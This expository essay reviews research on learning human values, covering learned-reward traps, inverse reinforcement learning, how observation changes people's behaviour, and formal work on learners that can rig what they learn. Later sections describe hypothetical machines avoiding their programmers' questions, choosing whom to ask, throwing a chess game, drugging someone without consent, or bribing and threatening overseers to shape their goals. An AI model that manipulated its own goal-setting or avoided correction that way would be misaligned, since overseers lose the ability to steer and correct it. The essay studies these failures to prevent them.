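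Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example in which it is harmful for a machine to like the same stepping stones as people do. The machine starts in an ordinary state, and each attempt to leave has a small chance of success. When it succeeds, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can either stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start.

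Suppose the goal is worth 100 units and each attempt to leave succeeds one time in 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 units, or about 0.97 a step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 units instead of its true value of minus 1, the full round appears to earn about 1.03 a step, and staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5. The machine therefore stays there for good, and the person loses one unit at every step, the worst possible result in this world. The general theorem covers any learned reward that mixes true and anticipated reward. If the share of anticipated reward stays above some fixed amount, however small, the machine gets stuck once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

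The theorem applies only to this small world, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings. But they cite a real case from 2018, in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward, while staying at the top of the ladder kept producing it.

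A learner with the wrong model of how people choose will mistake means for ends, but this does not prove that people's ends are impossible to learn from their choices. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a better model, which adds the person's estimate of what follows an episode to the reward within it. The learner fits both quantities and afterwards uses only the reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the person's goals even if her estimate is mistaken. If the driver takes the river road because she wrongly thinks it is faster, for example, a learner that assumes she knows the journey times would have to conclude that she likes the river very much.

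Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them falsely believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so the two gave different answers. The learner recovered the same goal from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons from each, or about 41 a day for a year, to bring its typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards.

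Learning went faster when both episodes in a pair ended in the same place. The person then expects the same future after either episode, so only the reward along the way can explain her choice. Alice, for example, would choose between two lunches that she believes will leave her equally healthy. Such pairs may be rare in her ordinary life, so someone would probably have to construct them. The proof also requires that her preferences have the form of a reward function, and that she imagines the future consistently, with nothing in a short episode having permanent effects. The simulated people fit this model because the researchers programmed them to choose by it.

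### Changing the tasks

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning would disappear if the learner could see the same person in different circumstances. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, for example because one is the other with every number doubled. Amin and Singh regard this as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. The kind that matters, which they call experimental ambiguity, arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment the learner has seen but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

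They illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may want to reach only x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x goes that way. A learner can't tell which is true, however long it watches the agent in this maze. If someone moves the walls, the agent's new route may reveal that it does like y, and a further maze can show how much. In their example, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

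Amin and Singh then prove that a learner with complete control over the environment can remove all the experimental ambiguity, to any chosen precision, in a small number of experiments. The learner first pairs up the states and sets up the environment so that from either state in a pair, the agent can stay or move to the other. Its choices show which state it prefers. Half the states drop out in each round, so repeated rounds find the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the learner lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If the agent takes the gamble, the learner lowers the chance of the best state in the next round, and if it refuses, the learner raises that chance. The chance at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward.

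Each round can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For a world of 1,000 states, about ten rounds find the best state, ten more find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles determine every other state's reward to within one per cent of the range, for a total of 27 environments. The learner still needs a lot of information about the agent, because it has to see what the agent would do from every state in each environment.

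Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for a learner to have such power over someone's surroundings, so they also test a learner that can only add walls. In a simulated maze of 100 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes picked by the better of two random schemes, the largest error was about 0.97. When the learner chose each new maze for how much it would reveal, the largest error was about 0.27.

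Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the mazes, and less came from the learner choosing them carefully. This is encouraging for a learner that observes rather than interferes, since floods, roadworks and new shops change people's circumstances anyway. But people's circumstances, unlike the random mazes, are usually related to what they want. The driver may have chosen her house partly because it was near the river. When two neighbourhoods have different roads and different habits, the learner can't assume that the same sort of people live in both.

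Choosing the tasks is an intervention. Amin and Singh write that their learner "can manipulate the environments on which the agent acts", and they compare it to a psychologist who builds mazes for a mouse and a marketer who studies visitors to a website. The subject has to live with the changes the learner makes. If a learner closed the main road for a week to find out how much the driver disliked the river road, it would get unusually good evidence, but it would also make her late for work.

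Variety is still needed when the person is a willing partner. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a later paper on learning from a series of tasks, notes that the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considers only one task, and that the ambiguity persists there even though the person can actively help the robot. Variety doesn't remove every doubt either. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in each environment, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that without some such assumption, even knowing what a person would do in every situation doesn't determine her values.

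### What remains open without intervention

The less a learner intervenes, the fewer hypotheses about a person's values it can rule out. Suppose four explanations fit the driver's preference for the river road: she likes the view, she hates the traffic lights on the main road, she stops at a bakery on the way, or she believes the river road is quicker. Watching her on ordinary mornings rules out none of them. If the bakery closes for August and she still takes the river road, the learner can rule out the bakery. If a flood slows the road and she takes it despite knowing about the delay, the learner can rule out speed. But the traffic lights may never fail on an otherwise normal morning, and then the learner cannot tell whether she likes the view or hates the lights, however long it watches. It could find out in a few days by asking her or by having someone switch off the lights.

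The remaining doubt is harmless if the learner only ever has to recommend one of the two roads, because it can recommend the river road under either hypothesis. The doubt matters when the learner could offer her something new, such as a third road through a wood, with no lights and no river. She would be glad of it if she hates the lights, but would miss the view if she loves the river. A learner that may not ask or experiment has to either leave out the new road or guess whether she would like it.

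## How being watched or questioned changes people

A driver who slows down because of a camera notice has changed her conduct. A question about the two roads may change her reports, meaning what she says when asked, and eventually her values, meaning what she wants for its own sake. A change in conduct may end when the camera is removed, but a change in values would also affect choices that nobody has recorded.

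Researchers cannot measure values directly, so they infer them from what people do and say. An experiment that seems to show a change in values has usually shown a change in what people did or said, which may have other explanations.

### Playing a game to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested what people do when they know that a machine will learn from them. They ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who cared only about money would accept anything above zero. The researchers told only some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In all five experiments, the people who believed they were training an AI changed how they played to make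 the AI fairer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from the team's university, WashU.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by the same team (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. Participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of a share of $10, half supposedly from a person and half from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted those up to $3 as unfair. In the first experiment, they told 110 people that they would train an AI and meet it in a later session, and told a control group of 103 people nothing about training. The trainers rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

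To test whether the trainers only wanted better offers in the later session, the second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups rejected more of them than the controls, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the trained AI, with similar results.

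Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants little in these two experiments. The researchers paid each participant 5 per cent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost ten cents if that round was chosen and less than half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might put their own gains first if more money were at stake.

The training groups also saw a webcam icon and a reminder that their choices were training an AI, so they may have behaved better only because they felt watched. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprinted newspaper report, describes a test in which the team removed the icon. Participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer. This suggests that the prospect of teaching the AI had its own effect, although participants still knew that someone was recording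 their choices. A group that saw the icon but heard nothing about training would better separate the two influences.

The most surprising result came two or three days later, when participants returned to play again. The researchers told them explicitly that they were no longer training an AI, but those who had done so earlier kept playing the same way, even though the first session had taken only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new way of playing had become a habit. The same behavior could also come from a wish to be consistent, or participants may have come to care more about fairness. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, also warned in the WashU release that training an AI may have just brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. The team had not asked participants about their motives.

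In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) followed this up with three experiments in which the AI learned to respond to offers. Some participants expected to make offers to it themselves in a later session. They could profit by accepting low offers, which would earn them money immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that they were relying more on intuition than on calculation. This extends the earlier finding to a different kind of training, but it is not an independent replication because the same team used the same game.

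A change of this kind could reverse what a learner concludes. Suppose someone accepts $2 offers 60 per cent of the time in ordinary life but 45 per cent of the time when she is training an AI. Under the formula used for the two roads, with β at 1, her ordinary choices imply that she values accepting 0.41 units more than rejecting, and her training choices imply that she values it 0.20 units less. A learner that saw only her training choices would get her ordinary preference backwards, though those choices may still be the better evidence of how she thinks an AI should treat people.

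Lauren Treiman, who led the research, told Government Technology that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. She said drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, so a car that had learned perfect driving might be more dangerous there.

### Users who manage their own recommendations

Treiman got the idea for her experiments from her own habit of swiping quickly past some social media videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether other people also change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm recommends. They built a music player and randomly gave 750 participants different instructions. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end of the study, while the other half knew only that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn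 about people's musical preferences.

Participants first listened to songs as they normally would. Before a second session, each read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. The researchers controlled which songs were played, so differences in recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour. People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time.

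The half of participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently, on almost every measure, from the half who did not, although both read the same descriptions of the algorithm. Cen and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were trying to get better recommendations and not just to please the researchers. Without this comparison, the earlier result might only show that participants press the buttons an experimenter mentions. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did something similar on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like because they fear hearing too many similar ones, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

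In the researchers' model, this can happen without any change in what people like. A naive user responds to each song in whatever way she enjoys most at that moment. A strategic user responds in the way that gives her the most enjoyment over all the songs she expects to hear, given what she believes about the algorithm. If there is only one song, the two behave identically.

For example, suppose a listener would get 2 units of enjoyment from a sentimental ballad and nothing from skipping it. She believes that playing it will bring her five more ballads, each worth 1 unit less to her than the song it replaces. She therefore expects to be 3 units worse off if she plays the ballad, so she skips it. A learner that treats skipping as dislike infers that she dislikes a song she enjoys, and each ballad she skips strengthens that inference. This can happen even if her belief about the algorithm is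 false. A learner that ignored skips would still collect distorted data on listening times if its users thought skipping counted.

This is the clearest case here of people's behavior changing while their values stayed the same. Cen and colleagues did not measure enjoyment directly, but they assigned people to groups at random, so those who pressed the buttons so often are unlikely to have just happened to feel more strongly about music.

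### Asking people and making them choose

Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *The Question-Behavior Effect*, combined randomised trials on health behaviour and found an effect of only about 0.09, with signs that studies showing an effect were more likely to be published. If half of a group would have acted without being asked, these effects would raise the share to roughly 60 and 54 per cent respectively.

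These are changes in behavior after questions about what people will do, so they bear more directly on "Will you take the river road tomorrow?" than on "Which road do you like better?" The closest evidence on questions about preference comes from experiments in which people rate several things, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. Psychologists long took this as proof that choosing changes what people like.

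Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that this design would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings are noisy, and the choice provides extra information about what the person liked all along. Suppose a listener's real liking for two songs is 6 and 4 out of 10, but she happens to rate both at 5. She then has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the song she really prefers. When she rates the songs again, her ratings average 6 and 4. The chosen song is therefore 2 points ahead on average if she chose the one she prefers, and 2 points behind if she chose the other. Overall, the chosen song gains an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 points, over the rejected one, although her liking for both songs has stayed the same.

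Their remedy is a comparison group that gives both sets of ratings before making the choice. A choice cannot affect ratings that came before it, so any gap between the two sets in this group comes from the noise. Only a larger gap in the other group counts as change. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined experiments that avoid the problem and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

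Choosing therefore does seem to affect how much people say they like things. This is better evidence of changed values than the ultimatum game provides, because the ratings are about liking itself. But people are still reporting how they feel, and someone who wants to appear consistent may rate her chosen song higher without enjoying it more. If a learner relies on comparisons, its early questions might help create the preferences it finds with later ones.

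### Training annotators to fit a model

Developers can also influence people's answers on purpose. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a better model of how people compare short episodes of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make people compare episodes the way a given model assumes they do.

They worked with three such models. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the episode with more reward. Under the regret model, they prefer the one with fewer or less serious mistakes. Under the change-in-expected-return model, as under Marklund and Van Roy's, people also count the reward they expect to follow the episode. In the researchers' example, a driving game, a car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the car collects three coins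 in three moves in one episode, scoring 0, and drives three squares directly towards the goal in another, scoring −3. If collecting the coins leaves the car six squares further from the goal than the direct route would, the first episode has more reward but the second shows better driving.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing the answers:

- They showed people the calculated partial return or regret for each episode. This brought answers close to whichever model they wanted, but a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.
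- They trained people to follow a particular model. This also worked well, until a follow-up experiment asked people to apply their training to a new task. Their answers there fitted no single model, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.
- They changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

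A learner that relied on the training in the new task would have wrongly assumed that people were following a model, so there would have been no reason to expect its estimate of the reward to improve.

The researchers say they changed how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This distinction is fairly easy to maintain in a game with fixed points, where a coin is worth one point however someone judges an episode. It would be harder if annotators were judging advice or political arguments. Training someone to judge advice by its long-term results, for example, might also change what she wants from advice. Still, the experiments show that some influence on people's answers can make those answers better evidence, so a learner that avoided all such influence would not necessarily learn people's values more accurately.

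### Talking to an AI

Using a system can also influence people even if nobody designed it to measure preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. In two of their experiments, they ignored the choice and randomly assigned partners for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

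Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. People who had talked to an AI also rated its emotional support about 0.9 standard deviations higher than they had expected to. Those among them who had originally wanted a person came to expect as much support from an AI as people who had wanted an AI expected at the start. In contrast, people who wanted a human listener and got one found the conversation less supportive than they had expected.

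After five minutes of conversation, the share of people wanting an AI was about 25 percentage points higher among those assigned to an AI than among those assigned to a human listener. Most of this gap seems to come from people who tried talking to a stranger and were then more willing to do it again. The group sizes implied by the paper's statistical tests show that about 68 per cent of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among people assigned to a human, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5. The questions before and after the conversation differed a little, and every group had a conversation, so the data do not show how people's answers would have changed without one.

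Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Participants' preferences about whom to talk to shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This shift was not limited to the minutes after a single conversation. However, the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to ChatGPT.

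These shifts are all in what people say they would choose and what they believe about their options, and they need not be changes in values. Someone who wants sympathy without being judged, and finds that an AI is better at this than she thought, may choose it next time because she still wants the same thing. She is like Alice, who would switch to ice cream if it were just as healthy as vegetables. If a month of conversations with the AI left her caring less about being close to other people, her values would have changed, but asking whom she would talk to next wouldn't show which had happened.

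### Can the learner correct for its own effect?

Someone who favours learning from observation could reply that these effects are small and that a learner can correct for them. Some of the effects are small. Asking people about their intentions changes what a few in every hundred do, and the sums people gave up for fairness were mostly pennies.

Small effects still matter if they all push in the same direction, because collecting more data does not reduce them. Suppose a driver takes the river road on 60 per cent of mornings when nobody is watching and 65 per cent when she knows about the camera. After 100 mornings on camera, the learner's 95 per cent interval runs from about 56 to 74 per cent, which includes the true figure of 60. Pooling 10,000 mornings from drivers like her narrows the interval to between about 64 and 66 per cent, which excludes it.

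If the learner knows how large the effect is, it can simply subtract five percentage points, just as it could subtract the dashboard app's influence from the reward of the river road. But to find the size of the effect, it has to compare people it observes with similar people it doesn't observe, and by definition it has no data on the second group.

The experimenters also observed their comparison groups. In the ultimatum game, for example, they recorded the control group's choices. The experiments therefore measured only the additional change when people learn that they are training an AI, not the change from taking part in a study. To learn what people do when nobody studies them, a value learner needs to account for the effect of being studied, which these experiments did not measure.

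Developers could get a comparison group by observing some people without telling them. This would often work, but it would give developers a reason to use hidden cameras. Alternatively, they could vary how noticeable the observation is and estimate what people would do without it. If the driver takes the river road on 65 per cent of mornings with a large notice in her car and 63 per cent with a small one, a straight-line extrapolation might give 61 per cent with no notice. But if simply knowing about the camera makes most of the difference, the true figure without observation could be much lower, and varying the size of the notice would not reveal this. Data from somebody else's roadside counter would help only if the drivers it recorded were similar to the ones with cameras and did not react to the counter.

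Comparing the same people during and after observation is no more reliable. The participants in the ultimatum game kept playing the same way days after they had stopped training an AI. A learner that compared their two sessions would find no difference and wrongly infer that training had not affected them. For the same reason, even an unnoticed camera might record habits that an earlier learner had caused.

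An average correction would also be wrong for many individuals. Suppose half the users of a music player press "like" twice as often as they otherwise would, and the other half behave naturally. Dividing everyone's likes by 1.5 gives the right total but leaves the first group's likes a third too high and the second group's a third too low. A correction could also stop working once users learn of it. In Cen and colleagues' model, strategic users respond to what they believe about the algorithm, and a correction changes the algorithm. If they find out that each "like" now counts for less, they may press the button more often or start using listening time to get the same result, and the developers will need to measure the effect again.

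When the learner changes what a person does or says, it is clear that the correction should recover what she would have done or said without the learner. If the learner has changed her values, subtracting the change gives an accurate picture of what she used to want, but acting on it could mean overruling what she wants now.

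## Whether the learner can change what it learns

The drawback of correcting for a learner's influence is that it requires knowing how people would have behaved without that influence. In their 2020 paper on online learning, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues avoid this requirement by working out formally when a learner cannot change what it learns. Their condition allows a learner to film the driver or question her every week, as long as facts outside its control already determine what it will conclude.

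### A machine that would rather not ask

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains the problem with a machine that gives equal probability to the moral view that cakes are valuable and the moral view that deaths are. The machine can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which view is correct, and it will fully accept the answer.

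Suppose the machine gives equal weight to two views, one that values each cake at 1 and one that values each death at 1, and can ask which is right. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths. If the machine judges these outcomes by its present values, one cake scores 0.5 and three deaths score 1.5. Asking therefore averages 1 and not asking scores 1.5, so the machine doesn't ask. The remedy is to score each possible future by the values the machine will have in that future. Asking then scores 1 or 3, an average of 2, while not asking still scores 1.5, so the machine asks.

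This remedy fails when the machine can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking still scores 1.5. The machine already has enough evidence that cakes are valuable, but its values change only when it hears the answer, so it avoids the programmer. If cakes had been easier to make, it would have sought out his answer.

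A machine with a good model of people could also influence the answer. Armstrong suggests that it might choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, word the question ambiguously, or bribe or threaten them. Threats are clearly interference, but even an honest interviewer has to choose when to ask and how to word the question, and those choices can affect the answer.

His solution borrows from probability theory. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of something ought to be convinced today. Armstrong applies the same rule to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u (his term for a reward function) and every action a:

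E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

The machine may expect to learn a lot, but it must not be able to predict which way its values will change, or to choose that direction by its actions.

A machine can satisfy the equation and still avoid asking the programmer. Suppose it can make either three of the easier thing or one of the harder, and will find out whether cakes or deaths are easier before it acts. It expects the programmer, if asked, to say that the right thing is whichever is harder to make. This answer favours neither cakes nor deaths, so the equation holds. But hearing it would reduce the machine's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the machine avoids asking. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are hard to make. He did not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

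He also proposes a design that makes the machine indifferent to changes in its values. Suppose it expects to score 10 if it keeps its utility function u, and 3 under a new function v that its programmers want to install. When they make the change, the design adds the difference of 7 to its score:

new score = v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

The machine expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or speeding it up. But it has no reason to maintain the equipment that lets programmers update it, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. A machine that doesn't care which values it receives also has no particular reason to avoid disturbing the people who choose them.

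### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

The 2020 paper gives a more general account. A learner acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, which produces a complete history h. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process ρ (rho) as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the history is complete:

P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is very broad. It includes a machine that writes a goal on the ground and then adopts whatever it reads there.

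The learner's policy π (pi) determines its actions, and the environment μ (mu) determines what it observes in response. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a probability for each possible one. These probabilities are its prior, ξ (xi).

A process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule η (eta) that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every history:

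P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all environments μ

Each possible world already has a right answer, or at least fixed odds for each answer, and the history only helps the learner work out which world it is in.

Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the process might select after history h, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, whatever has happened up to some point g, the following sum is the same for every policy the learner could adopt from then on:

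Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h), summed over all complete histories h

If the sum differs between policies, the process is riggable, and the learner can shift the expected result through its actions.

This matters because of how such a learner scores its policies. It evaluates each history by the reward function that the same history led it to adopt:

value of π = Σ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

A learner can raise this value by doing better at a given goal or by ending up with an easier goal, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

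### One question and three priors

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The table shows the expected reward from asking each parent, depending on what the child believes beforehand.

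| The child's prior | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to favour either career, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

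If the parents agree, either both favor banking or both favor medicine, and the child can find out which by asking either one. If the child knows that they disagree, there is nothing to discover, and the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child will ask the mother, who favors banking, because banking pays more. The question and the rule for accepting the answer are the same in both cases.

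When the parents' answers are independent, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child can't push the expected result towards banking. But the process is still influenceable. In some families, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain about banking, even though the family could be one of these, so the fixed rule would have to count these as banker families. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain about medicine, so the rule would also have to count the same families as doctor families, which is impossible.

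In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process resembles a treatment that has no effect on any individual patient, while an unriggable one resembles a treatment that has no effect on average. With independent parents, switching from the father to the mother changes the child's career from doctor to banker in one kind of disagreeing family and from banker to doctor in the other, so the two effects cancel out.

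All these labels depend on the learner's prior. If a learner wrongly believes the parents always agree, its learning process counts as uninfluenceable under the definition, and it has no incentive to ask one parent rather than the other. But if the parents actually disagree, the learner's career will still depend on which one it asks. The definition guarantees that the learner can't expect to gain by steering the answer. It also guarantees that the answer is beyond the learner's control, but only if the prior is realistic.

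### Manipulation with a fixed average

A learner can gain from influencing its goal even when the expected result of the learning process stays the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin toss decides which side a machine plays. If it plays white, it gets a reward function that gives 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, it gets one that gives 1 when black wins. Before the toss, the machine can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The machine still presses the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

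Another way to exploit an unriggable process is to settle a question at random. An earlier forum post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, raises this problem for cases where the real learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose a learner thinks the driver is equally likely to prefer the river road or the main road, and would need a month to find out which. It scores 1 for choosing the road she prefers and 0 otherwise, so until then it can expect only 0.5. If its learning process also allows a coin toss to settle the question, it can toss a coin, become certain at once and expect a score of 1. Because the coin is fair, the average result hasn't changed, but the learner has learned nothing about her.

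Armstrong's stricter 2015 condition would rule out the chess machine's trick. If the coin lands heads, pressing the switch changes the machine's reward function with certainty, even though pressing it makes no difference on average.

Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper seems to reduce the difference between the two properties. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart gives the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function as the original process after every history, so the learner's best policy is also the same.

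However, the facts that the counterpart learns about can be very strange. For the child with independent parents, the counterpart assigns a family where both parents say banker a reward of 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which no parent would want for a child. A family where the parents disagree gets half the banker function plus half the doctor function. After the mother says banker, these two families are equally likely, and their rewards average to exactly the banker function.

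The chess machine also has a counterpart in which the colour that ought to win is already settled. The coin is rigged so that the machine plays that colour if it leaves the switch alone and the other colour if it presses the switch. The observations have the same probabilities as before, and the machine still presses the switch and throws the game. But its goal now depends on a fact it cannot change, and the switch only affects which side it plays. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that explains the paper, notes that the theorem may require "impossible" environments. A coin that responds to a switch it isn't connected to would be one. An uninfluenceable process with a bizarre enough prior can therefore behave just as badly as a manipulable one.

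*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later post, replaces the independent parents with a ghost who has already decided on a career and possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The robot can't tell the two cases apart by asking its question, but it could if it found a diary. The ghost's diary would change the robot's expectations about both parents' answers equally, whereas the mother's diary would tell it more about her answer than about the father's. If her diary raised the chance that she will say banker to 80 per cent, asking her would be worth 8.2 and asking the father still 5.5, so the process would be riggable. Without a common cause behind the answers, unriggability is a coincidence that new information will usually destroy.

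### The child in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated robots on a version of the example, using a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The robot moves around a grid of 12 squares. The money is one step north of its starting square, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the robot's reward. Reaching the money earns 10 if the robot's goal is banking, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if its goal is medicine. If the robot hasn't asked anyone, it weights the two goals equally.

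The researchers compared a standard robot, which adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits, with a robot whose goal is whatever the mother would have named. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the robots expect | Standard robot's own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the robot that follows the mother's hypothetical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
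| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard robot walks to her, hears the answer it already knew, and walks back to the money. The trip wastes 0.4, because the robot's rule gives it the banker goal only after it has asked.

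When both parents are certain to say doctor, the standard robot asks neither of them. Its undecided goal gives half weight to the money, so it takes the money and scores 4.9. By the correct standard, it has gained nothing and incurred the penalty for one step. The machine in the example with the cake and the deaths also refused to learn, but here the robot's owner goes without the stethoscope as a result. Agreement between the parents isn't always enough to prevent rigging, because the robot's goal still depends on whether it asks them, even though it knows what both will say.

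When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard robot asks the father because he is closer. If the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong career and ends up with −0.3. The average of this and the 5.2 it expects when they agree is 2.45.

This last shortfall depends on treating the mother's answer as correct, which the experiment assumes and can't establish. If the father's answer were correct, the standard robot would score its full 5.2, and the robot that follows the mother would drop to 2.25. The experiment does show that a standard robot's goal can depend on the length of a walk. The pointless trip and the refusal to ask are more clearly faults, because in those cases the robot already has the information it goes to collect or avoids asking for.

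### Losing by every standard

The pointless trip to the mother is worse for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty: choosing a policy that is sure to do worse than some alternative according to every reward function the learner might adopt. In their simplest example, the child knows that the parents disagree, and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. Asking the father would be better whichever career is right. But asking the mother leads to the banker function and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 1, so the child asks the mother despite the penalty.

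A comment on the forum post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more disturbing example. A machine can ask someone to try heroin or give it to him without asking. If it gives him the drug, it will see his ecstasy and learn a reward function that assigns 5 to giving him heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, he will say no, and it will learn one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Both functions rate asking above giving. The machine still gives him the heroin without asking, because it scores each action with the reward function that action would lead it to learn, and 5 is more than 1. The commenter found it odd that the machine knows in advance how each action will change its reward function, and riggability does require this.

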